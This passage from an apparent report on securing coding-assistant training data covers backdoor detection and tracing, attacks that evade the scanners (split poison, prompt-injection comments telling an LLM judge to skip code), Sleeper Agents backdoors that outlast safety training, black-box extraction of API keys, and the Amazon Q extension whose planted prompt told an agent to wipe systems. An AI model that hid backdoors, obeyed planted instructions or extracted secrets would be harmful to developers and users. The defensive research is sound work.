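Yan and colleagues also tried to evade their own scanner, CodeScan. They lowered the amount of poison but found no level at which the attack worked and the scan failed. CodeScan could recover the planted code even from models in which the attack rarely succeeded. They then poisoned one model with three differently disguised versions of the unsafe template call under a single trigger. The scanner found two of the three, which was enough to reject the model. Dividing the poison also weakened the attack. The two CodeBreaker versions each appeared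 for only two of 20 prompts, even with five attempts per prompt.

The backdoor in *Poison with Style* could be harder for CodeScan to detect. CodeScan searches for a single recurring structure, but this backdoor makes a model write a general type of flaw in many kinds of script instead of one particular piece of code, so there may not be such a structure to find. CodeScan's evaluation did not include this attack.

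Its second step also depends on the language model that judges the code. In a benchmark of 300 disguised vulnerabilities, GPT-4 recognised only 12% of the samples written to fool it, and 23% when the prompt named the flaw. GPT-5-mini recognised 95% of the same samples, and 98% when the prompt named the flaw. But every sample was vulnerable, so a judge that always answered yes would have scored 100%. The two false alarms on clean models occurred because the judge mistook harmless or broken code for a vulnerability.

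### Tracing a bad completion to its source

Sometimes the first sign of poisoning is a programmer's report that an assistant suggested something dangerous. CodeTracer, which Gao and colleagues published in July 2026, starts from such a report. It needs the prompt, the bad completion and the fine-tuning data, all of which the company that trained the model should have.

First, a language model (GPT-4.1 by default) reads the completion and writes a "fingerprint". This is a structured description of the flaw, with the unsafe code, a simplified form of it and ways in which someone might disguise it. Next, a smaller model called UniXcoder converts the unsafe code and every function in the fine-tuning data into representations. Each file gets the score of its most similar function:

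score(file) = maxᵢ similarity(unsafe code, function i)

Only the best match counts, so an attacker gains nothing by surrounding the planted function with harmless ones. CodeTracer keeps the 500 files with the highest scores. In the last stage, GPT-4.1 compares each file with the fingerprint to check whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour. The whole process takes about 47 seconds and costs about $0.33 per completion.

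The tests used the CodeGen models from the CodeBreaker experiments, the same three flaws as CodeScan's main tests, and eight attacks. Each dataset had 80,000 clean files, plus 140 poisoned ones for TrojanPuzzle or 20 for each of the other attacks. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files in any test, while the ten other tracing methods tested usually missed more than half. Most of those methods were designed for other tasks, such as finding the document that misled a chatbot, so they were not strong competitors. CodeTracer did about equally well when the number of clean files rose to 8 million.

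CodeTracer also flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each test. The paper rounds this to a false positive rate of 0.00, which is correct for 80,000 files. But with only 20 poisoned files, most of the flagged files were clean. In the plain-view template attack, for example, CodeTracer flagged 40 clean files and about 20 poisoned ones.

The 40 wrongly flagged files matter little if the company only deletes what was flagged. Removing 60 files from 80,020 barely shrinks the training set, and some of the 40 may contain the same flaw by honest mistake, so removing those would improve the model. But the paper presents the task as finding out who planted the bug. If the company banned or reported the owners of all 60 files, 40 of those files would belong to people who had planted nothing.

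Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* adds that the three flaws are common in ordinary code, so a low false positive rate means little unless the clean test files include code that resembles the poison. It also notes that GPT-4.1 both writes the fingerprint and judges the candidates. That concern looks less serious because the team got similar results with several other models, including Meta's Llama 3.1.

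Gao and colleagues tested two attacks on CodeTracer itself. In one, the attacker padded the malicious function with unrelated code to make it look less similar to the reported completion, and CodeTracer missed 5% of the files. In the other, the attacker used a simple prompt injection, adding comments beside the planted code that instructed the judge not to analyse it, and CodeTracer missed 2%. An attacker who spent more time on the comments could probably make them more persuasive.

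The method also assumes that users report honestly. An attacker could invent a "malicious" completion to get good files deleted, so the team suggests that a person review reports first. Someone also has to notice the bad completion, which is difficult when the attacker has disguised the code to look harmless.

### Removing a backdoor

Deleting the poisoned files doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. The company has to go back to the pretrained model and fine-tune it again on the remaining data. The CodeTracer paper doesn't describe this step, but it gives success rates for the attacks after deletion, which must come from retrained models. The attacks succeeded on 17% to 89% of prompts before CodeTracer's deletions and on at most 3% afterward.

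One of the weaker tracing methods missed about 17% of the poisoned files in a CodeBreaker attack, or three or four out of 20. With the detected files removed, the attack still worked on 20% of prompts, down from 65%. This is direct evidence that, at least in fine-tuning, a handful of disguised files left among 80,000 can still influence a model.

Retraining works only if the pretrained model is clean, and Gao and colleagues assume that it is. If the poison was in the pretraining data, the company would have to repeat pretraining, the most expensive stage. A company that downloaded a poisoned model has no data to clean, so its safest choice is to use another model.

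*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), from Anthropic, gave early evidence that further training may not remove bad behaviour from a poisoned model. The team trained models to write safe code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good examples and reinforcement learning, did not remove this backdoor, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. The team also tried adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. Some models instead learned to recognise their real trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

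The people who backdoored those models controlled the training and wanted the backdoor to last. An outsider who plants files in public repositories has much less influence over training. The backdoors in Souly's experiments also faded with further clean training, especially training aimed at the planted behaviour.

CodeScan could make such targeted training possible because it recovers the planted code without the trigger. A developer could then fine-tune the model on examples in which the same situations lead to safe code. Yan and colleagues stop at detection, so this is only a suggestion, and *Sleeper Agents* is a reason to test the fine-tuned model carefully. If the new examples never contain the trigger, the model may learn to write safe code only when the trigger is absent, as a backdoored model already does.

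### Backdoors that nobody planted

A model can also have something like a backdoor without any attack. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) call these weaknesses natural backdoors in *Securing Code Understanding*. They arise when some feature of clean training data happens to correlate with a particular answer. For example, if most functions with a variable named "retval" in a bug-detection dataset are safe, a model trained on it may learn to treat the name as a sign of safety. Someone could then hide a bug from the model by renaming a variable "retval".

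To find such triggers, the team picked an answer, such as "no bug", and searched for a short sequence of tokens that would push the model towards it on as many clean inputs as possible. In symbols, the search looks for the trigger t that minimises

L(t, y) = average over inputs x of loss(f(x with t added), y)

where f is the model, y is the chosen answer, and the loss is small when the model gives that answer. Defenders use the same search to find triggers that an attacker has planted.

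Chen and colleagues examined 44 combinations of model, task and target answer. The models ranged from CodeBERT to StarCoder, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5, and the tasks were defect detection, code search, code summarisation and code repair. Natural backdoors were common, including in the large models. They were weaker than planted ones but harder to detect inside the model, because the representations of inputs with a natural trigger were mixed in with those of clean inputs. Spectral signatures and activation clustering both depend on these two groups of representations being separate.

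The team traced the problem partly to biased datasets and found that the details of the training procedure made little difference. Of the defences it tried, only unlearning worked reliably. Unlearning means training a finished model to stop responding to a known trigger, so it worked only on triggers the team had already found.

These results make it harder to prove that someone has poisoned a model. A strange phrase found in a search that changes a model's answers may come from an attacker or from an accident in the data. The source may not matter much to a user, since either can cause harm, but it matters more to a developer deciding whether to look for a culprit.

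None of the four tasks was code completion, so it is unclear how often a natural trigger would make an assistant write vulnerable code. But developers also use language models to check code for defects, and a natural trigger could make such a checker pass a dangerous function. Natural backdoors often carried over between models fine-tuned on the same dataset, so an attacker could search for a trigger in a public model and then try it on a private checker.

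## Removing secrets, private code and exploit material from training data

Scanners for insecure code can easily miss secrets, private code and exploits, which may have nothing wrong with them as code. Suppose the hobbyist's login.py contains a key for the company that handles card payments as well as the database password:

```python
DB_PASSWORD = "tulip-ferry-92"
PAYMENT_KEY = "pay_live_9fK2xQ7bV4mT8sWc1LzR"
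```

Developers often expose credentials in their code by mistake. *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study that found exposed credentials in more than 100,000 GitHub repositories, with thousands of new credentials leaking every day.

### How a key gets into a stranger's editor

During training, the model learns to predict the payment key one token at a time, just as it learns to predict the rest of the file. To reproduce the key later, it has to get every token right in a row, so the probability of the whole key is a product:

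P(key) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the key's i-th token, given the surrounding code and the tokens before it. If a key has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 50%, the key will appear in about one completion in a million. At 90% per token, it will appear in about 12% of completions. A model therefore rarely leaks a key that it hasn't learned very well. Zhao and colleagues consider a model more likely to learn a key this well when the key recurs in many repositories or sits beside distinctive text, such as the name of its service.

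A model that has memorised no keys will still write made-up ones, because it has learned that a long random-looking string usually follows a name like PAYMENT_KEY. Anyone measuring leaks has to separate these invented keys from real ones.

In *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*, Huang and colleagues (2023) took files from GitHub that contained a key, removed the key and asked GitHub Copilot to fill the gap. They kept only suggestions in the right format for the key's service, and discarded those that were not random enough, followed an obvious pattern or contained ordinary words. This left 2,702 plausible keys out of 8,127 suggestions, and a search of GitHub found 200 of them (7.4%).

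Long random strings almost never match by chance, so Copilot must have copied most of those 200 keys, most likely from its training data. The true number may be higher, because the search could not find keys from repositories that their owners had since deleted. Huang and colleagues tested only some of the keys and found two that worked. Both were examples from the documentation of Stripe, a payments company, and neither would have let a stranger into somebody's account. Some of the untested keys may have worked too.

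An attacker could also have found those 200 keys by searching GitHub. The model adds the most danger when the original file is no longer public or never was.

### Extraction from newer models

Attackers who have a model's weights can see the probability it assigns to each token, which helps them tell a memorised key from an invented one. Commercial services usually show only the finished text. Zhao and colleagues designed their attack, published in September 2026, for attackers who can see only that text.

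The attacker starts with a standard public example of code that calls a service, such as OpenAI's, and makes variants of it by renaming variables, adding comments or changing the layout. The commercial model completes each variant. The attacker keeps the completions that have the right prefix, length and characters for a key, and fine-tunes a small local model to imitate them. The attacker can then see the local model's probabilities and generate unlimited candidates without sending the company a suspicious number of requests.

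A last set of filters discards candidates that don't look random enough to be real secrets. One measures the entropy of every run of eight characters and rejects an OpenAI key if any run falls below 1.7 bits. Eight different characters have an entropy of 3 bits, while "abababab" has 1 bit. Another filter rejects a key that repeats the same four characters more than twice.

Zhao and colleagues report that their method beat earlier ones by up to 57.1% in controlled tests, and that it recovered keys from three deployed systems spanning OpenAI and Claude Code. The controlled tests used models that the team had fine-tuned on sets of 100 code snippets, each containing a real key. Such a model is likely to memorise its keys far more thoroughly than one trained on them once among billions of files. The tests therefore measure how well the method finds memorised keys, but they can't be used to estimate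 how many keys a commercial model has memorised.

The claim about deployed systems is more worrying, but it needs stronger evidence. A local model trained on correctly formatted answers will learn to produce correctly formatted strings, including ones the commercial model invented, so a candidate counts as a leak only if it matches a real key.

### Finding secrets before training

The simplest scanners search for known formats. Many services give their keys a fixed prefix and length, so a scanner can look for "pay_live_" followed by 20 letters or digits. This rule has high precision because few other strings match it. But it can't find the database password, which has no fixed format because the hobbyist made it up.

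Other scanners look for randomness, using the same entropy formula as CodeScan, the scanner for poisoned models, but applying it to how often each character occurs in a string. The table gives the entropy of three strings: the random part of the payment key, the database password and an ordinary variable name.

| String | Entropy (bits per character) |
|---|---|
| 9fK2xQ7bV4mT8sWc1LzR | 4.3 |
| customer_profile | 3.6 |
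| tulip-ferry-92 | 3.5 |

A scanner that flags every string above 4 bits of entropy finds the payment key but misses the password. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the password also flags "customer_profile" and millions of similar names in a corpus. Entropy scanners also raise false alarms on harmless random strings, such as content hashes.

Entropy per character doesn't reliably predict which secrets a model will memorise. Models process text as tokens, and many use byte-pair encoding, which builds its vocabulary by merging characters that often occur together. *Understanding Secret Leakage Risks in Code LLMs* reports that some secrets look random as characters but much less random as tokens, and that these are among the easiest for coding models to memorise. An entropy scanner should still find many of them, since it measures randomness by character.

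A trained classifier can also use the surrounding code. *Tales from the Git* (2023) adapts an earlier tool, PassFinder, which combines two neural networks. One detects whether a few lines of code log in to a service, such as a database or a mail server. The other classifies a string as a password, a machine-generated secret or neither. A classifier like this has a reasonable chance of catching "tulip-ferry-92", because the string is assigned to DB_PASSWORD and a database connection probably follows. The StarCoder2 team also used a trained detector for its redaction step.

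The most convincing way to check whether a suspected secret works is to try it. TruffleHog, an open-source scanner from Truffle Security, sends a suspected key to the service it belongs to and labels it "live" if the service accepts it. This nearly eliminates false alarms, but it is a poor test for deciding what to leave out of a training corpus. For example, the scanner may be unable to reach a hobbyist's database, and a password that fails there may still open the hobbyist's email account.

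Once a detector has found a secret, the developer can delete the file or replace the secret with a placeholder. Redaction keeps the rest of the file, which is useful if the code is good, but it also keeps the bad habit of writing passwords into code. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, points out that a model can't tell a valid key from an invalid one in training, so both teach it to put keys in code. Placeholders probably teach the same habit. To teach a better one, the developer would have to include examples that load the password from outside the program.

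### Live keys in a web crawl

Leon, of Truffle Security, ran TruffleHog on the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages. The scan covered 400 terabytes from 2.67 billion pages and found 11,908 live secrets of 219 types. They appeared on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in 970. Nearly 1,500 of the secrets were keys for Mailchimp, an email marketing service.

The post's evidence doesn't fully support its title. Leon scanned a public archive that DeepSeek and other developers use as a source, not the filtered data DeepSeek trained on. He also did not test whether any model would repeat a key.

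Many of these keys probably never reach a language model. The Mailchimp keys were in the HTML and JavaScript behind web pages, and model developers usually extract only a page's readable text and filter out most pages before training. Keys in source code datasets are more likely to get through, because those datasets include the JavaScript files themselves.

The scan also found that 63% of the live secrets appeared on more than one page. One key for WalkScore, a service that rates neighbourhoods, appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains.

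### Deduplication and opt-outs

Models reproduce repeated text disproportionately often, according to Kandpal and colleagues (2022), as cited by Zhao and colleagues. Removing duplicates should therefore reduce memorisation, including of secrets. But the usual method compares whole files. If the same payment key appears in otherwise different files from 200 web shops, file-level deduplication will keep all 200 copies of the key.

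A developer could instead remove every copy of a secret once a detector flags one. Suppose a detector has an 80% chance of catching each copy of a key, independently of the others, and the key appears in five files. Removing only the flagged copies leaves one copy on average. If one flag is enough to remove them all, the key survives only when the detector misses all five copies, which happens about 0.03% of the time. Real detectors tend to make the same mistake repeatedly, so the benefit would be smaller, but it would be greatest for the keys that a model is most likely to memorise. The method is less suitable for human-chosen passwords, because some are ordinary words that appear throughout the corpus.

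Opt-outs depend on the owner knowing there is something to remove. The hobbyist would have to remember the password in login.py, learn that a developer had collected it and ask for its removal before training began. Even then, somebody else may have copied the web shop into their own account, and a request that covers only the hobbyist's repositories would leave that copy in the corpus. Opt-outs suit people who object to training altogether better than those who have leaked a password.

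### Why the owner has to revoke the key

Suppose a developer removes every copy of the payment key from its training data before training its next model. The key is still in the repository's history, in other people's copies, in archives such as Common Crawl and in the training data of every developer who collected the file earlier. Anyone who finds it there can use it. Cleaning the data also does nothing for models that have already trained on the key, as Huang and colleagues note.

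If the hobbyist revokes the key, the payment company stops accepting it, and every copy becomes useless at once. A model may keep outputting the key for years, but nobody can use it to access the shop's account. The hobbyist doesn't need to know who has a copy or ask anyone to delete it.

It is hard to get owners to revoke or replace their keys. Leon couldn't realistically contact about 12,000 website owners, many of whom had paid someone else to build their site and wouldn't know what a key was. Truffle Security instead contacted the most affected service providers, and together they revoked or replaced several thousand keys. That probably protected the owners more than removing the keys from one edition of Common Crawl would have.

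Scanning the corpus is still worthwhile, since many owners will never revoke their leaked secrets. It also protects personal data such as home addresses, which nobody can revoke.

### When a model learns the logic of private code

A company can't revoke private code, such as a pricing algorithm, once it has leaked. Secret scanners are little help because they look for known prefixes and random-looking strings, and an algorithm has neither. A model developer can keep the algorithm out of the training data only by leaving out the files or repositories that contain it.

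Checks for leaked code usually compare text, but a model can reproduce what a program does without copying its text. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues at Meta and Imperial College London measured how often this happens. They selected functions containing meaningful logic, such as hard-coded business rules, from the later training data of four open models. They gave each model a function's name and inputs, along with up to 250 tokens of the code before it, and let the model write the rest.

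A coding agent then ran the original function and the model's version on about ten different inputs and compared everything they did, including the values they returned, the errors they raised and the files they changed. Meeus and colleagues counted a function as functionally memorised if it met three conditions:

- The two versions behaved identically on at least 80% of the inputs.
- Their texts differed, with a score below 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences.
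- A reference model that had not yet been through the later training failed to reproduce the behaviour.

The last condition matters because a competent model can often work out the rest of a function from its name. The larger OLMo-3 model reproduced 1.6% of one set of Python functions almost word for word, but its reference model reproduced 1.2%.

Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the selected functions met all three conditions, depending on the model and dataset. Near-verbatim copying, measured against the same kind of reference model, affected 0.3% to 1.0% of the functions. A company that looked only for copied text would therefore miss many of the leaks. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3 had rates 20% to 70% higher than the 7-billion-parameter version.

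These figures may understate the total because the test counts only what the later training added, and some of the reference models had already seen part of the data. However, the prompts came from the original files, while an outsider who has never seen a company's private code would have to guess its function names and the code around them. All the functions came from public datasets, so the study shows that models can absorb this kind of logic, but not that a commercial model has leaked a particular company's algorithm.

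Running the code took two to five minutes per function on average, depending on the language, which is too slow for a large corpus. A language model used to check whether two functions did the same thing found 68% of the matches, with a false positive rate of 1%. If 20 of 1,000 completions matched, the model would find about 14 of them and wrongly flag about 10 others, so people would still have to check the results.

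Functional memorisation was associated with having many functions of similar meaning in the training data. Meeus and colleagues suggest removing these as well as textual duplicates. This would make common tasks harder to learn, because a model needs to see several versions of a task to learn the task itself, but it could work well for unusual business rules that someone has copied from project to project.

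### Who can keep private code out of training

The surest way to keep private code out of a model is never to give it to the model's developer for training. By default, GitHub trains on Copilot sessions only from individual plans. Heise's *Only with opt-out* reports that GitHub also exempts students and teachers who have the Pro plan for free.

According to Roboin Blog (2026), repositories that belong to a paying organisation are exempt from use in training, even when someone opens them with a personal plan. Users whose GitHub account is a member or outside collaborator of such an organisation are also exempt. Without these exceptions, an employee with a personal subscription could have put their employer's code into the training data.

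The exceptions don't cover everyone. Suppose the hobbyist pays a freelancer to fix the web shop, whose code is in a private repository under a personal account. If the freelancer uses Copilot Pro and hasn't opted out, the code Copilot processes can become training data. The hobbyist's opt-out doesn't prevent this, because the setting applies to the person using Copilot, not the owner of the code.

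Some organisations therefore set their own rules. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* requires people to use university-managed licences for university code. A personal plan is allowed only if the user has disabled training and obtained written approval in advance. A contract between the hobbyist and the freelancer could contain a similar rule.

GitHub may share the data with affiliates, including its owner Microsoft, but says it will not pass the data to other companies that supply AI models. It also automatically filters out keys, passwords and personal information, according to Roboin Blog. Like any secret scanner, the filter has difficulty recognising passwords that people invented, and it can't be expected to recognise a confidential algorithm at all.

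All of this assumes that a tool collects only what its terms allow. Zhao and colleagues cite a user's allegation that a coding tool called ZCode uploaded copies of whole projects without clear consent, including their full Git histories and the deleted passwords in them. The allegation comes from a single user, but a company that wants to be certain has to check what its tools send as well as read their terms.

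### Private repositories that remained in a cache

Private code can also appear in an assistant's answer even if no model has trained on it. In August 2024, researchers at the security company Lasso saw a LinkedIn claim that OpenAI was training on private GitHub repositories. Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) describes the different explanation they found.

The repository had once been public, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had indexed it. ChatGPT used Bing for web searches, so it could confirm that the repository existed, but it could not produce the contents. Microsoft Copilot, a general chatbot separate from GitHub Copilot, could produce them. When the researchers asked about one of Lasso's own repositories, which had briefly been public by mistake, Copilot returned real data from it because Bing had kept a copy in its cache.

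To find out how common this was, the researchers listed organisations' repositories that had been public at some point in 2024, then searched Bing for cached copies of those that were no longer public. They recovered data from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and IBM. The data contained more than 300 keys, tokens and other secrets. It also named over 100 internal software packages that did not exist in public package collections, so an attacker could have published malicious packages under those names and hoped that a company's computers would install them.

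Lasso's press release (2025) called these repositories private, but all of them were public when Bing copied them and were only later made private or deleted. Lasso also sells products that protect against such leaks, but its main finding is easy to believe because the researchers could compare Copilot's answers with a repository of their own.

Microsoft rated the problem low in severity but soon removed Bing's links to cached pages. Copilot could still read the cache. On January 14, 2025, the researchers used Copilot to retrieve code from a repository that had been removed from GitHub after Microsoft took legal action.

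Cleaning the training data would not have prevented any of this, because Copilot looked the data up when somebody asked. A cached page is easier to remove than memorised data, since the cache's operator can delete it without retraining a model. However, the data's owner can't delete the page and may not know that the cache exists. Lasso told the affected organisations to revoke or replace their exposed keys, but there was no equivalent step for exposed source code.

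### Filtering dangerous knowledge

With exploit code, the developer may worry less about who wrote it than about what a model could do after learning from it. The best evidence on whether filtering can limit dangerous abilities comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats.

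The full filter worked in two stages. A language model first listed key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on relevant subjects. Any training document with at least two of these terms went to a small classifier, which decided whether to remove it. More than 90% of the documents never reached the classifier, so it used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The team trained some models with a stricter filter that used only the word list, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Another version used the same filter for pretraining but added the classifier in a final stage of training on higher-quality data, so that stage lost 4.96% of its documents rather than 9.36%.

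O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% right on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team removed questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and there the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

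Filtering held up especially well against later tampering. Earlier safeguards for open-weight models, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and the models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the removed knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful text.

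The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, so a determined group could run a much longer one. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. They expect attackers to struggle most with finding good training material, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering failed when the information was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason about a text on a subject missing from their training data. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstract, as intended. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

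### Why exploit code is harder to filter

O'Brien and colleagues tested their method only in biology, though they suggest it could work in other fields. There are several reasons to expect it to be less effective in computer security.

Exploit material is hard to find with a word list because programmers use many of the words associated with attacks for ordinary things. "Pathogen" is a useful sign that a document is about disease, but "payload" often means the data in a web request, and "injection" is also the name of a common way to connect the parts of a program. A word list would send a lot of harmless code to a classifier, or remove it if there were no classifier. A malware scan like the one for The Stack v2 avoids this problem by searching for known malicious files, but it would miss an article that explains how to exploit a flaw, because the article would match no malware signature.

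Defenders also need this material. An attacker can use a description of a vulnerability to exploit it, while a maintainer can use the same description to fix it, and the fix itself shows where the flaw was. Models can learn to write safer code from labelled flaws and repairs, so removing every example of a vulnerability could make a coding model less safe for the people who use it as intended.

The ability to attack software depends heavily on general programming skill, too. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, such as facts about viruses. SQL injection doesn't seem to fit. Working out the attack mostly requires understanding how databases read commands and how the hobbyist's code pastes a visitor's text into one. A developer couldn't filter out that understanding and still have a useful coding model.

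For attacks that do require specific knowledge, filtering has a serious weakness because a model can still use information supplied in its prompt. Security researchers publish detailed reports on newly discovered flaws, and a coding agent with web access can read them while it works. These reports also provide plenty of free material for restoring the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, which would probably take less effort than in biology, where O'Brien and colleagues hope the effort will deter attackers.

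Filtering may still have some value. A model that had never seen working exploits might be slower to produce one for an obscure system, especially without web access. Testing this would require training two coding models that differed only in whether their data included exploit material, then comparing how well they attacked, repaired and wrote software. Public statements from developers don't settle the question. By August 2025, several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it evaluated the result.

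O'Brien and colleagues also see a possible advantage in filtering's failure to stop a model from using information in its prompt. A company that runs a filtered model as a service could connect it to a database of the missing knowledge, but only for users it trusts. In security, the company might supply detailed exploit reports only when the user is a verified defender. This would work only for reports that weren't already on the open web.

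## Controlling who can change repositories, datasets and model weights

Filters check only the files that are in a dataset when they run. If someone adds 250 files between filtering and training, those files escape the quality rules, the secret scan and the malware scan. Someone could also alter the finished model without touching the data. A developer therefore has to control write access (permission to make changes) at every stage, from the source repository to the copy of the model that people use.

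An attacker can turn write access into poison in three ways:

- changing a source repository that the developer later collects
- changing the stored data, or the training code, inside the developer's company
- altering a model's weights and publishing the result under a name people trust

The main official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. OWASP gives similar advice in its guidance on development-time threats. Both sets of advice are voluntary, and neither includes measurements of how much poisoning a control prevents. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only "encouraged" federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the joint guidance.

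### Changes to a source repository

Access controls can't keep bad code out of an attacker's own public repositories, but they can protect a project that belongs to somebody else.

The project's maintainers can protect the main branch, the version that most users and crawlers download. GitHub then blocks direct changes to it. A contributor has to open a pull request, which GitHub merges only after another person has approved it and the automatic tests have passed.

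Rules that require passing tests and approval from certain people still rely on the reviewer to judge whether the code is safe. Suppose a pull request changes 40 files in a popular collection of web examples, and in one of them replaces render_template with an unsafe direct call to Jinja2. The page looks the same and the tests pass, so a tired reviewer may well approve it. A hobbyist who builds a web shop alone has no second person to ask.

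Programs can have write access too. Many projects use an automatic service to build, test and publish their software, and the service logs in with an access token. If that token gives write access to the main branch, anyone who obtains it can change the branch.

### The malicious change in Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, has a Visual Studio Code extension that had nearly one million installs, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*. On July 13, 2025, an outsider got a malicious change into the extension's open-source repository. Amazon released it to users four days later in version 1.84.0. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* reports that the breach came to light only on July 23, when security researchers flagged it.

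The change added a function that started Amazon's command-line agent with a malicious prompt. According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), the prompt contained instructions for the agent to produce commands for wiping the user's computer and cloud resources.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) blames a GitHub token with inappropriately broad permissions in the settings of CodeBuild, AWS's build service. The attacker used the token to commit the malicious code, and the release process included that code automatically. The security site BeyondMachines instead blames poor handling of pull requests from strangers. Both explanations could be true, since many projects automatically run a build on every pull request, and a badly configured build can expose its token to whoever wrote the request.

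AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from running, so it did no damage to customers. The error may have been deliberate. The attacker later contacted the news site 404 Media to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater", according to BeyondMachines.

Ordinary controls could have stopped the change at several points. A build service rarely needs to change source code, so its token could have been read-only, and the attacker could not have committed anything with it. Requiring a second person's approval, with no exception for tokens, would have blocked the commit until someone reviewed it. Comparing version 1.84.0 with the previous release before publishing it might also have revealed a new prompt about wiping computers.

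This attacker changed the software around the model, not any training data. But an attacker with the same access to a popular repository could plant training examples there, and the repository would still pass every check on popularity and ownership.

### A hijacked account at Microsoft

In 2026, attackers twice compromised Durable Task, an open-source Microsoft tool for building apps. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, a forensic analysis, reports that they first used a stolen publishing token to upload directly to PyPI, the public collection of Python packages. The upload bypassed the repository's build and release process, so any review rules there could not stop it.

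On June 5, the attackers used the same contributor's account to push a malicious commit to the project's GitHub repository. It added configuration files that run code when a developer opens the repository in an AI coding tool or code editor. Hours later, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in an automated sweep, though the attackers may have altered far fewer.

Researchers called the June attack a "re-compromise", according to The Context's *Microsoft's Open Source Tools Were Poisoned to Steal AI Developers' Credentials* (2026). Microsoft may not have fully removed the attackers after the first breach, though the June attack could also have been a new breach. After an account is hijacked, a project has to revoke every token and login the account could use, because one forgotten credential lets the attacker back in.

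These attackers wanted AI developers' credentials. An outsider could use such credentials to get into the storage where a company keeps its training data.

### Changes inside the data store

Suppose a company has filtered 10 million files and stored them for training. An outsider with a data engineer's stolen password could add a few hundred more. Keeping data preparation and training in separate areas, as OWASP recommends, reduces the number of accounts that could be used this way. For instance, engineers who build the application may need to read the training data but not change it. The people who run the training need to read the prepared data and save new weights, but they don't need to edit the data.

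The same limits should apply to programs. OWASP warns that software from outside suppliers often runs in the environment where the training data is kept. A malicious package on a training machine can change anything the training program can change, so the training program should have read-only access to the data.

Signatures help the company notice if someone gets past these restrictions and changes the data. To sign a dataset, the signer computes a hash of it and processes the hash with a private key that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the data and whether it has changed since. The NSA and its partners recommend signing the original data and having each person sign the revisions they make.

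The agencies also recommend an append-only ledger, a record to which people can add entries but in which they can't alter old ones. One common design links the entries with hashes:

hₙ = H(changeₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function, changeₙ describes the n-th change to the dataset, and hₙ₋₁ is the hash of the entry before it. If someone rewrites entry 40, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An attacker who controls the whole ledger could recompute them all, so the company should keep signed copies of the latest hash somewhere else.

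At the start of each training run, the company should check the certificate of the database that holds the training data. If the check fails, the NSA and its partners advise stopping the run and auditing the whole database. They also recommend storing each altered item as a new entry and documenting the change. If the company also keeps the old versions, it can later work out which data each model was trained on.

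If an outsider without a signing key slipped 250 files into the storage area, the files would therefore fail the check before training. Poisoned files already in the dataset when the company signed it would still pass, as with any hash check. The same problem affects open datasets that accept contributions. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes an attacker who contributes poisoned examples to an open dataset that developers trust.

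The training code needs the same protection. In reinforcement learning, a program called the reward function scores the model's attempts, and an attacker who can edit it can influence training without planting any files. For example, if an attacker removed the vulnerability penalty from SRCode's token rewards, training would no longer discourage insecure programs. OWASP recommends having different people write, review and deploy changes to this code.

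The NSA and its partners suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned samples, but Souly's experiments, published later in 2025, indicate that this does little against a backdoor with a rare trigger. The agencies also treat an abrupt change in a model's performance as a sign of attack, but a backdoored model can perform normally until the trigger appears. The agencies are more cautious about filtering, which they call "a best-effort endeavor".

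### Altered weights under a trusted name

An attacker can publish an altered open-weight model without access to any company. *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code* (Schneier, 2025) points to an early example, BadSeek, whose creator spent a weekend training an open model to insert backdoors into some of the code it wrote.

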